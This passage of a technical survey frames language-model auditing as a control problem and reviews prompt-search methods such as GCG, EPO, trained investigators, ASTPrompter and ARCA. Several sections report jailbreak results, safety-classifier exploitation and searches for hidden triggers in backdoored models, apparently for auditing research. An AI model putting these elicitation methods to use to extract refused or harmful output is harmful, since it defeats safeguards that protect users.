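In a conversation, the natural step is a whole exchange. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, define a dialogue as a random control system in which each model response depends on all the earlier responses and user inputs. Equivalently, the state is the transcript so far, the control is the user's next message, and the dynamics are the target model writing its reply. If a search proposes a whole transcript with user messages $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and model replies $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the defect is

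$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(a_n \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}, u_n).$$

The sum includes only the model's replies. A user message that nobody would send violates a constraint on the controls but leaves the dynamics intact, and fluency measures that violation. An auditor who adds the two scores together should also record each one separately, because a natural conversation containing an impossible reply can get the same total as a bizarre conversation containing only genuine replies.

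Because the model's replies are random, the best control may be a rule for choosing messages instead of a fixed list of them. For example, a model might answer an opening question in one of two ways with equal probability, with a different follow-up succeeding after each. An auditor who writes both messages in advance succeeds half of the time, while one who reads the first reply before choosing the second message always succeeds. Engineers call this use of the reply feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that a user who interacts only through messages sees the model's output but can neither read nor set its internal state, which makes this axis harder to control than the ones inside the network.

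### From layer to layer

Between layers nothing is random. The state is the set of hidden states for all the tokens after layer $k$, written $z_k$, and the dynamics are the next layer, $\phi_k$. An unmodified model gives the user no control at this level except at the start, where the prompt determines $z_0$. The defect is an ordinary difference between vectors,

$$d_k = z_{k+1} - \phi_k(z_k),$$

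and its length is a distance between activations. Once the prompt is fixed, exactly one sequence of hidden states has no defects, namely the one that the model computes.

Work on steering vectors, which alter behaviour by adding to the hidden states during a run, already uses this picture with a different emphasis. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write a steered layer as

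$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the steering vector, applied to the last token only. Comparing the two equations gives $u_k = d_k$. What they treat as a control is, for an auditor looking for a prompt, precisely the defect.

Their method minimizes the squared distances from the desired activations plus the squared norms of the steering vectors. They have used it both to reduce toxicity and to jailbreak models. Under the auditor's reading, it is a collocation problem with a penalty on the defects, except that the penalty never increases to force the defects to zero, because the user of a steered model is willing to leave the steering in place.

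Skifstad and colleagues also find that the layers behave almost linearly near the states that real inputs produce. A given layer's derivatives at different such states are strongly correlated, so one set of derivatives can be used for many inputs. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) uses a similar regularity to compute the steering that shifts a concept by a chosen amount with the least energy, and shows that this steering still works in the full transformer. It took less energy than common heuristics such as steering equally at every layer. In the terms used here, that energy is the smallest violation of the layer dynamics that produces the shift while the prompt stays fixed. An auditor instead wants a different prompt that produces the shift without violating the dynamics.

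However, the raw distance between activations can be misleading. Typical activation lengths vary from layer to layer, so Skifstad and colleagues scale their targets separately for each layer. A defect of a given length may be trivial in a late layer but drastic in an early one, and later layers can also amplify it.

### Five constraints that a search can loosen

A real failure has to satisfy the dynamics along all three axes, use permissible controls and come from the deployed weights. A search could drop any of these constraints or replace it with a penalty.

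| Constraint | Its place in the control problem | A loosened version | A measure of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts must be real tokens | Permitted controls | Choose the input vectors freely, as in a soft prompt | Distance from each vector to the nearest token's vector |
| Responses must be sampled from the model | Dynamics between tokens | Write or edit the response and score it | $-\log p(y \mid x)$, or a divergence |
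| A conversation must begin at its beginning | Starting state | Start from an invented transcript | Improbability of the invented model replies |
| Hidden states must follow from the input | Dynamics between layers | Add steering vectors or replace activations | Distance between activations, scaled by layer |
| Weights must be the real ones | The function that defines the dynamics | Search on a retrained or otherwise altered copy | Size of the weight change, or divergence between the two models' outputs |

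The auditor can loosen the first four constraints and still check every candidate against the true dynamics. Loosening the last one means working on an altered copy of the model, where even a candidate with no defects follows the wrong dynamics. Similarly, a plan that is perfect in a learned world model may fail on a real robot.

In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) sort interventions in a related way. They class prompting as open-loop control, which sets the input without reacting to what follows. Steering is feedback based on the internal state, and model editing changes the parameters. They want to change how a model behaves in use, so they count a steering vector that works as a success, whereas an auditor looking for a prompt has to remove the vector again. The open-loop label also suits a single prompt better than a conversation,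 where the user can respond to each reply.

### What prompts can reach

Before searching for a prompt, it would help to know whether a suitable one exists. Bhargava and colleagues define the question for a model with a fixed piece of text $x_0$, in front of which the user may place a prompt. An output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it. They assume greedy decoding, so that each prompt has one outcome, and they exclude the trivial case in which the user simply writes the output. With $R^k(x_0)$ as the set of outputs reachable with at most $k$ prompt tokens, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset of texts and desired outputs if

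$$\Pr\,[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,] \le \epsilon.$$

They measured this for three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, using passages from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The desired output was always a single token. They used a simple greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens, and a gradient-guided method called greedy coordinate gradient for longer ones.

| Desired next token | Models | Share reached with 10 or fewer prompt tokens |
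|---|---|---|
| The one that actually follows in the article | All three | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model rates most likely | All three | At least 85% |
| One drawn evenly from the whole ranking | Falcon-7b | 46% |

The 97% figure, which covers 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, is the least surprising result, since a model often ranks the true next word highly without help. The last row is more relevant to auditing. Among the tokens the search reached, the required prompt length had little to do with how unlikely the token was at first. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after four or fewer prompt tokens. An output's very low probability in ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that no short prompt can produce it.

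These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can miss prompts that work. They may also overstate what a real user could do, since the prompts did not have to make sense. Success with single tokens doesn't extend to long responses. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens gives about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, and under greedy decoding each one produces a single response. For a given $x_0$, those prompts can therefore reach at most one in $10^{48}$ of all possible 20-token strings. An auditor may look for an exact long response that no short prompt can produce, even if many short prompts lead to the same behaviour with different wording.

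#### A limit for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are out of reach, though only for a single attention layer. The layer receives $k$ prompt vectors, which the user may choose freely up to a length $M_u$, and the vectors of the fixed text, with lengths up to $M_x$. The user wants a particular output vector at each position of the fixed text. Without any prompt, the fixed text would produce its own output at position $i$. Let $b_i$ be the length of the part of it that is perpendicular to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel that part, and it can't do so if

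$$b_i > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = a_V M_u\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}, \qquad \alpha = M_u M_x\,\frac{a_Q\,a_K}{\sqrt{w}}.$$

Here $a_V$, $a_Q$ and $a_K$ are the maximum factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector, $w$ is the size of the key vectors, and $g_i$ is the total attention score, before normalization, that position $i$ gives to the fixed text. The limit on the right grows in proportion to the number of prompt tokens, so a longer prompt can overcome a stronger influence from the fixed text.

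The theorem shows one good use for a loosened problem. It lets the prompt consist of any vectors up to the given length, so if it rules out an output, real tokens within that length can't produce it either. An output it doesn't rule out may still be unreachable. The limit can also be very loose. If $\alpha$ is 10, the factor $e^\alpha$ is about 22,000, and few targets would be far enough away to exceed the limit. The theorem also doesn't cover a whole model with all its layers.

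Three years later, Nosrati and colleagues restate this bound without tightening it. They list limited control over outputs of several tokens as one of prompting's weaknesses, and say that steering has no formal theory of reachability. They pose the same six open questions about controlling language models as Bhargava and colleagues, including how control works when a model reasons in intermediate steps.

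#### Estimating reach by sampling

More recent progress has come from treating the model as a black box. Cheng and colleagues draw random inputs, run the dialogue and record which of $N$ possible outcomes occur. To see every outcome whose probability is at least $p$, with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to take

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's workings. With two outcomes, behaviour present or absent, and 95% confidence, it takes about 3,700 samples for $p = 0.001$ and 3.7 million for $p$ of one in a million.

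The method discards outcomes rarer than $p$ as negligible, but those are the outcomes auditors look for. The probability $p$ reflects both the random choice of inputs and the randomness of the model. If a prompt triggers a failure every time but the sampler draws it only once in a million tries, that failure would fall below any practical threshold. "Unreachable" here means unlikely under a chosen way of sampling inputs, whereas Bhargava and colleagues ask whether any suitable prompt exists.

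In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a stated degree of formality between 0 and 1, and after each story told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal. They counted an outcome as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of the opening contexts. Without examples in the request, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback stated both the formality requested and the formality produced. The experimenters had checked that some input could produce each requested value, so the gaps were limits of that script of requests and corrections. A search over all possible messages might have filled them.

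### Where the analogy strains

A token can only be swapped for another token, whereas a thruster's force can change by a tiny amount. With continuous controls, the valid trajectories usually form a connected surface that a solver can follow by making small corrections. The valid trajectories of a language model's layers are isolated points, one for each prompt. For 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, these points lie in a space of about 13 million dimensions. A search can move continuously through the space between them, but it may stop where there is no prompt nearby.

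Under greedy decoding, a prompt either produces a given response or doesn't. When tokens are sampled randomly and none has a probability of exactly zero, every response is possible after every prompt, so asking whether the model can produce it is no longer informative. The auditor has to decide how improbable a response may be and still count as a failure. That threshold could be very low for a model that will have a billion conversations. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that planning across several tokens could treat the random draw as a disturbance, as an engineer might treat a gust of wind acting on an aircraft. But a sampled token can have a more lasting effect than a gust usually does, because it can decide whether the model refuses.

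Multiple shooting is harder to apply to text because the state keeps growing. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so two segments of a plan only need to agree on where the robot is. A text state includes its whole history, so the end of one segment matches the start of the next exactly only if the two transcripts are identical word for word. In practice, a search would need a looser match, such as two conversations with the same gist, but the model might respond to those differently. The search also can't undo a bad step by steering back to an earlier state, because whatever the model has written stays in the context.

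The most serious difference is that a user who sends a single prompt cannot apply any control after the start. In the ten-step doubling example, collocation removed every defect by adjusting the control at that step. If the fifth token of a response is improbable, the search must instead change the response or find a prompt that makes that token more likely, and a new prompt changes the probabilities of all the other tokens too. The constraints also lose the simple structure that helped in the doubling system, where each one linked three neighbouring variables. Here every term in the defect depends on the entire prompt and all the response tokens before it.

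Attention gives each response token a direct connection to the prompt. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that the gradient along such a connection need not weaken with distance, whereas it decays exponentially in networks that pass all information through a stable state of fixed size. A fixed response may therefore avoid this decay, which is one of the problems collocation was meant to solve. Conversations also restore some of the missing control, because a user message precedes every reply. If the third reply in a proposed transcript is improbable, the search can rewrite the third user message and keep the first two exchanges, but it must then check every later reply.

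## Searching over prompts alone

In a search by shooting, the auditor changes only the prompt and runs the target model to score each attempt, so any success is something the real model does with a real input. If the goal is one exact response, or a high activation somewhere inside the network, a single forward pass gives the score, and the main difficulty is choosing the next prompt.

### Swapping one token at a time

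With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it by one token. Testing them all would take 600,000 runs of the model. Gradient-guided search estimates their scores together instead. A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and the score responds smoothly to the numbers in these vectors even though tokens themselves are discrete. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then replacing token $a$ there with token $b$ changes the score by approximately

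$$g_i^\top (e_b - e_a),$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. One backward pass gives $g_i$ for every position. The program shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, draws some swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each altered prompt and keeps the best. A wrong estimate can waste a trial, but it can't produce a false success, because the forward pass has the final word.

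The standard version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that Bhargava and colleagues used for their longer prompts. It usually ends in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a reward for fluency and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log m(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}).$$

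Here $f(t)$ is the quantity of interest, such as the activation of one neuron. The second term is a weight $\lambda$ times the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens under a language model $m$. The negative of that average is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is lower for more fluent text.

The right value of $\lambda$ varies from target to target, so EPO evolves several prompts together, each for a different value. Thompson and colleagues used eight prompts, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.1 to 10. In each round, EPO shortlists 512 tokens per position, makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token in each, and runs the model on all 256 variants. For each value of $\lambda$, it keeps the variant that does best, even if it came from a prompt evolved for a different value. Every 30 rounds, it keeps only one prompt and rebuilds the population from it, which helps the search escape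 dead ends. A search of 300 rounds tests about 77,000 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU.

The search produces prompts ranging from fluent ones with a weak effect to unreadable ones with a strong effect. One search was for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B continue with "dog". The program rejected any prompt containing "dog", because it otherwise tended to repeat the word. One fluent result ended "can quickly startle a", and the raw score for "dog" was 1.58 below that of the leading alternative. Changing "a" to "your" put "dog" 0.97 ahead. The strongest prompt, a jumble of word fragments and brackets, raised the lead to 4.62. Its perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, was 18,840, compared with 91 for the version with "your".

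Much of EPO's advantage over searching existing text may come from such unnatural prompts. Thompson and colleagues picked random directions in the model's hidden states and looked for text that pushed the states as far as possible along them. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text when its prompts were unrestricted, but the scan did slightly better when EPO was limited to prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the range of ordinary 12-token passages.

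#### Where the estimates mislead

The gradient estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate from one embedding to the other. Suppose the true change after a fraction $s$ of the distance is $s - 2s^2$. The initial slope predicts a gain of 1 at the far end, but the true change there is a loss of 1. With the signs reversed, a good swap looks bad and never reaches the shortlist. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a search for tokens that models mishandle, tries to avoid such errors by considering only a small neighbourhood of tokens, on the grounds that these approximations are most accurate near their starting point.

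Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured the problem on features of the model Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the model's hidden states, found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder, that ideally corresponds to one recognizable pattern in text. At each step of recorded GCG searches for 50 features, they tested 64 swaps from the gradient's shortlist. Swaps near the top of the shortlist were barely more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When they instead drew swaps from the model's predictions of likely tokens, many of the swaps that helped had poor gradient estimates.

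A search that changes one token at a time would be prone to getting stuck even if its estimates were perfect. Thompson and colleagues give the example of replacing a two-token word, where the search has to pass through a half-changed word that is less fluent and may not activate the target any more strongly. Results also depend heavily on chance. In 60 EPO runs on the same neuron, started from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

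Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts by adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then swaps tokens, choosing some replacements with gradients and others from the model's predictions, and keeps several separate groups of prompts so that variants of one prompt can't displace all the others. On 486 features, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG in 70% of cases and a higher activation than EPO in 79%. GCG beat EPO in 63%. These comparisons did not account for fluency, and GCG could use its whole budget to raise activation in six independent prompts, while EPO used some of its budget on fluent variants.

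Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached. Three raters who compared prompts for 60 features also didn't find the prompts with the penalty easier to interpret. But the raters were judging whether a prompt revealed the pattern that activates a feature. Auditors also care whether anyone might type the prompt, and people are unlikely to type a string of fragments, even if its pattern is obvious.

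A search can also avoid gradients through the model. Baker and colleagues sample sequences from their small transformers once, infer from them what kinds of sequence each model predicts, and then optimize prompts against those samples without running the model again. The same samples can be reused for any number of behaviours. This clearly beat GCG in some settings, including six-token prompts on one of their two kinds of synthetic data, but GCG did as well or better in others. The method depends on summarizing a model's predictions in a small table of numbers, which would be much harder for natural language.

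### Asking another model to rewrite the prompt

A search can avoid some single-token traps by replacing the whole prompt at once. In rewriting search, a second model is given earlier prompts with their scores and writes new ones. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes the basic loop and uses it to find instructions that improve accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics problems. The second model gets a few sample problems and a list of past instructions, sorted from worst to best. The program scores each new instruction and adds it to the list, keeping only the best because the model can read a limited amount of text. Like the cross-entropy method in control, this loop needs only scores and concentrates new attempts near the successful ones.

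Keeping only the highest-scoring prompts can limit the search to variations on one idea. *GEPA* (2025) records the best score on each training example separately, so a prompt with a mediocre average can be kept if it scores best on at least one example. It then picks one of the kept prompts at random to revise next.

Auditing uses the same loop to search for prompts on which a model fails. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search for questions that a model answers wrongly, limited to questions with known answers. A model proposes new test questions based on old ones, and the program arranges them in trees. One tree is for new topics and another is for questions similar to known failures. Within each tree, the program favours branches that have produced many failures or been tried few times.

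Some evidence suggests that varied, model-written prompts work well for auditing. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models whose hidden behaviours fall into 14 kinds, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent then audited the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the target. The agent did best with black-box tools, though tools that look inside the network sometimes helped. However, *AuditBench* tested whole audits, which involve more than optimizing a prompt for a known target. Success also varied with how the behaviour was trained into the model.

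### Training an investigator

Token-level and rewriting searches usually start again for each new target. Li and colleagues avoid this by training an investigator, a model that takes a desired response and writes prompts likely to produce it. Most of the computation then happens during training.

Generating a response from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response, and Li and colleagues use this to create training data. In their main test of the method, they took a million passages of web text, had the target model, Llama-3.1 8B, continue each one, and trained the investigator to recover the passage from the continuation. The resulting reverse model tends to write prompts on the right subject, but these prompts often make the exact response only moderately likely.

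The next step uses preferences. The investigator writes several prompts for a response $y$, and the program compares them in pairs. The winner $x^w$ is the prompt under which the target model gives $y$ the higher probability, and the loser is $x^l$. Let $p_\theta$ be the investigator and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its version before the update. The change in how readily it writes a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x) = \log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y).$$

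Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the investigator to maximize

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x^w) - r(x^l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Training makes winners more likely relative to losers, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the investigator stays close to its earlier version.

DPO often collapses onto a single strategy, such as telling the target model to repeat the response. To find others, Li and colleagues train a series of investigators and change the reward each time to

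$$\log p_m(y \mid x) - \mu \log p^{(i-1)}(x \mid y),$$

where $p_m$ is the target model, $p^{(i-1)}$ is the mixture of all earlier investigators, and $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. A prompt that the earlier investigators would readily write now earns less, so a request to repeat something loses much of its appeal. Each new investigator then joins the mixture. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimization method that builds up a solution by repeatedly solving a simplified problem and averaging in the answer.

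There is a tidy interpretation of what the investigator should learn. Li and colleagues' full objective rewards variety and fluency as well as success. If these have equal weight, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_m(y \mid x) + \log p_m(x) - \log p_\theta(x \mid y)].$$

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms equal $\log p_m(x \mid y)$ plus a constant, so the objective is highest when $p_\theta(x \mid y) = p_m(x \mid y)$. The ideal investigator therefore samples prompts according to how likely they are to have come before the response, assuming the target model wrote both. In practice, Li and colleagues give variety more weight than fluency.

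They tested the investigators on 4,096 continuations of web text. The scores below are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better, and entropy measures the variety of the prompts.

| Investigator | Average score | Average score of the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Mixture after four Frank–Wolfe rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

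The mixture's typical prompts are worse than the DPO investigator's, but its best prompts are better. An auditor who can test many prompts and needs only one to work should prefer the mixture.

DPO had a much larger effect on 574 harmful sentences that a model should not say. With 25 attempts at each sentence, it raised the success rate from 2.6% for the reverse model to 98.8%. This is less alarming than it sounds because the sample prompts that Li and colleagues print for this task, from every round of training, include the sentence and ask the model to repeat it. In these examples, the Frank–Wolfe rounds changed the wording of the prompts but kept the request for repetition.

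Requests that a model should refuse are a better test. The investigators found a prompt that worked against Llama-3.1 8B for all 50 requests tested. The same prompts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, for 26% of the requests. That rate fell to zero when the reverse model learned from synthetic chats instead of real ones. Real chats may contain jailbreaks that people wrote, so the investigator may be partly imitating those rather than discovering its own. Too many rounds of DPO also led the investigator to write gibberish, so training has to stop before then.

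### Charging for unlikely prompts

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method called adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to find failures in control systems such as self-driving cars and robots. An adversary disturbs the system and earns a reward for causing a failure through a likely sequence of disturbances, because a crash in ordinary traffic is a more useful finding than one that happens only after a series of freak events.

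For a language model, the state $s$ is the conversation so far, the adversary adds text $a$, and the target model continues with $s'$. The adversary's reward is

$$R = \alpha\, U(s') + \zeta\, U(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{|a|},$$

where $U$ is the probability of unsafe content according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, $p$ is the target model, $|a|$ is the length of the adversary's text, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The last term penalizes unlikely text, much as a spacecraft planner's cost penalizes fuel. Hardy and colleagues train the adversary with a relative of DPO. It writes two continuations at each turn, the reward picks the better one, and fresh pairs replace the old ones as the adversary improves.

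In each test, the adversary and Llama-3.1 8B continued a harmless Reddit conversation for three turns. The classifier rated 39% of Llama's replies as probably unsafe. The rate fell to 7.4% when a model fine-tuned on known toxic prompts, the best of the alternatives, replaced the adversary, and to 2.6% with an untrained adversary. The adversary's text had a cross-entropy of 3.67, compared with 3.07 for the untrained one and more than 4.2 for human-written provocations.

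Reducing $\gamma$ produced more unsafe replies but made the prompts less likely. Yet among the prompts from each method tested, the more likely ones tended to succeed more often. A search that doesn't account for likelihood can therefore produce strange text even where ordinary text would work.

The results have important limits. Hardy and colleagues attacked models that had not had the usual safety training for assistants. They used Llama Guard both to train the adversary and to measure its success, so the adversary may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The likelihood term also measures how likely the target model is to write a prompt itself, which can differ from how likely a user is to type it.

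### Comparing searches on ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built ContextBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, to compare searches on the same 715 tasks.

| Task family | Tasks | What the search must do | How well it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 205 | Write text that strongly activates a given feature | Highest activation, relative to the strongest known example in training text |
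| Stories | 500 | Rewrite one sentence so that a different word comes next | Score of the wanted word minus that of the original word |
| Planted triggers | 10 | Find what sets off a model's hidden behaviour | How often the search recovers the trigger |

They measure fluency by cross-entropy and compare only outputs between 3 and 9, since very low values often mean that a text repeats itself. This measure had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of a sample. The upper limit is still generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6 is about 400.

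Graham and colleagues also combined EPO with rewriting, so that the search could change several tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, the program regularly freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of others, and a language model that can fill gaps in text replaces the rest. The table gives the percentage of features on which each row's method reached a higher activation than each column's.

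| Method | Against EPO | Against GCG | Against GPT-4o alone | Against the best training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO | – | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| GCG | 6.3% | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.7% | 17.9% | – | 17.3% |

EPO beats GCG easily here, but GCG usually won in Cardoso and colleagues' tests. The fluency filter probably explains much of the difference, because it excluded most of GCG's outputs on these tasks. GPT-4o did badly even though it received a description of each feature and examples of text that activated the feature. Some descriptions were misleading, including one for a feature that mostly responded to the number 1.

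GPT-4o did best on the stories. It had the target word, and a good writer can see how to change a sentence to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". Gradients help most when the target is an activation that can't be reliably described in words. GPT-4o fell far behind on the features, but it dates from 2024, and newer models might narrow the gap.

### When the score stays flat

The searches for planted triggers mostly failed. One model gave wrong answers when a prompt contained the single-token password "flower". EPO recovered the password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, but the difference could be chance, since the rates come from random samples of 50 prompts per method. Neither method found a password of two or three tokens. EPO also never produced text that passed for a genuine sign of an audit. For a model that responded to news from after its training period, EPO's prompts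 scored 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to real headlines, though some mentioned suitable topics such as the war in Ukraine.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible three-token passwords. If the score rose whenever one token was right, a search could test each position separately and finish within 150,000 trials. But the search is little better than guessing if the score changes only when all three are right. Gradients don't necessarily help, because a partly correct password may barely affect the network. Some searches produced the target words without the trigger, for example by changing the question so that the model gave them for an unrelated reason. An auditor who didn't know a trigger existed might mistake this for the actual failure.

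The audit trigger provides good evidence that the score was the problem. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to recognize prompts that contained signs of an audit. When they ran EPO with the probe's output as its target, the resulting prompts set off the hidden behaviour nearly 100% of the time. The search method was the same, but the new score could rise gradually. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks.

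A judge model can give partial credit without such examples. *Value Probes* (2026) uses one to rate conversations from 0 to 100, with credit for movement towards the behaviour, but it uses these ratings to grade finished searches rather than to guide them. If no response moves in the right direction, this score is flat too. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the research group Transluce called the reward for very rare behaviours "pretty sparse" and described a smoother substitute, the propensity bound.

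Li and colleagues found that shooting can work poorly even when the behaviour isn't rare. When they trained investigators for rubric elicitation directly on the verifier's score, the investigators did no better than the reverse model, with both scoring −1.13. They then trained one model to write responses that satisfy the rubric and another to write prompts for those responses. This raised the score to −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts from which they had derived the rubrics. The rubrics described ordinary responses, so rarity can't be the main reason direct training did poorly. Perhaps a score for a finished response provides too little information about how to improve the prompt, whereas a specific target response makes it possible to see which of its tokens are still unlikely.

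The two-stage method elicited 85% of 3,600 common misconceptions from Llama-3.1 8B with 25 attempts per rubric. The reverse models for prompts and responses together elicited 82% without any preference training, so most of the success came from proposing a suitable response and working backwards to a prompt.

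## Searching over prompts and responses together

The two-stage method of Li and colleagues first proposes a response, then searches for a prompt that elicits it. A joint search keeps changing both, and can edit the response to suit the prompt or the prompt to make the response more likely. Of existing approaches, joint search is the closest to collocation over tokens.

### One prompt and one response

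Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, look for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with a high score $\phi(x, y)$, on the condition that greedy decoding from $x$ gives exactly $y$. Because the score covers both texts, it can describe a mismatch between them, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic response or a French prompt with an English one. A search can't follow an all-or-nothing condition, so they replace it with a penalty and maximize

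$$\phi(x, y) + \lambda \log p(y \mid x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a pair's log-probability counts relative to its score. Suppose one pair has a score of 5 and a log-probability of −8, and another has a score of 2 and a log-probability of −1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first pair has the higher total, 3.4 against 1.8, although the model would give that response only once in about 3,000 tries. With $\lambda = 1$, the second pair has the higher total, 1 against −3, and the model gives its response 37% of the time.

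Their search, autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent (ARCA), starts with random tokens in both the prompt and the response and changes one at a time, cycling through all the positions. It succeeds when greedy decoding from the prompt reproduces the response and the score passes a threshold, and fails if it runs out of steps first. The penalty only guides the search. Greedy decoding always reproduces a response with a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then have more than half of the probability at its position. Jones and colleagues found that it often reproduced much less probable responses too.

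The difficult part is choosing the next token for the response. If the search puts token $v$ at position $i$, the total becomes

$$\phi(x, y) + \lambda \log p(y_{<i}, v \mid x) + \lambda \log p(y_{>i} \mid x, y_{<i}, v),$$

with $v$ in its place in $y$. The middle term measures how well $v$ follows from the text before it, and the last measures how well the rest of the response follows from $v$. A gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the effect on later tokens. For the last token of the response there are none, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero.

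ARCA computes the middle term exactly, which takes little compute because one forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at position $i$. It estimates the other terms with gradients, averaging over several random tokens so that the estimate depends less on any one starting point. Like greedy coordinate gradient, it then tests the most promising candidates on the model.

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with two other optimizers, AutoPrompt and GBDA, on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). AutoPrompt relies on a single gradient estimate for everything. GBDA searches over a probability distribution for each token rather than the tokens themselves. In the first tests, they fixed the response and searched only over the prompt. The table gives success rates on GPT-2, averaged over prompt lengths.

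| Fixed response | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic comments that at least one run reached | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Names of US senators | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| Names of US senators, from lowercase prompts only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |

The first row leaves out comments that no run reached. With those included, every method failed on three-token comments more often than it succeeded.

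In the later tests the response could vary as well. One test required a prompt made only of harmless tokens and a response containing at least one toxic token, with no specific wording required. ARCA found such pairs reliably, while AutoPrompt never found one. Both optimized the same joint objective, so the contrast shows the value of the exact middle term, but not that a joint search does better than a search over prompts alone. To support that claim, Jones and colleagues argue that a search can change a response more easily by editing it directly than by editing the prompt that produces it.

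Some of the pairs were informative, such as GPT-2 continuing "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", which was out of date. Others were closer to noise, such as "faire affluent lieu versdu" followed by "is of the poor". When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to rate toxicity, the search returned non-toxic text that the network rated as toxic, so they switched to a fixed toxicity score for each token.

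Editing both the prompt and the response token by token did not become the standard approach. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) reviews related work that falls largely into two groups. Methods in the first group edit or rewrite the input, as greedy coordinate gradient does, and methods in the second change how the target model samples its output. The newer output-side methods get whole responses from a language model, so the responses are far more readable than ARCA's. These methods also work with a distribution over responses instead of a single response.

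### A bound that covers many responses

The probability of a single response can be a very loose lower bound on the probability of a behaviour. If a million responses show the behaviour and each has a probability of one in a billion, the behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000. A distribution $q$ over responses that show the behaviour can account for all of them.

Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives a bound on $P(x)$, the behaviour's probability after prompt $x$:

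$$P(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_{y} q(y)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)}\right],$$

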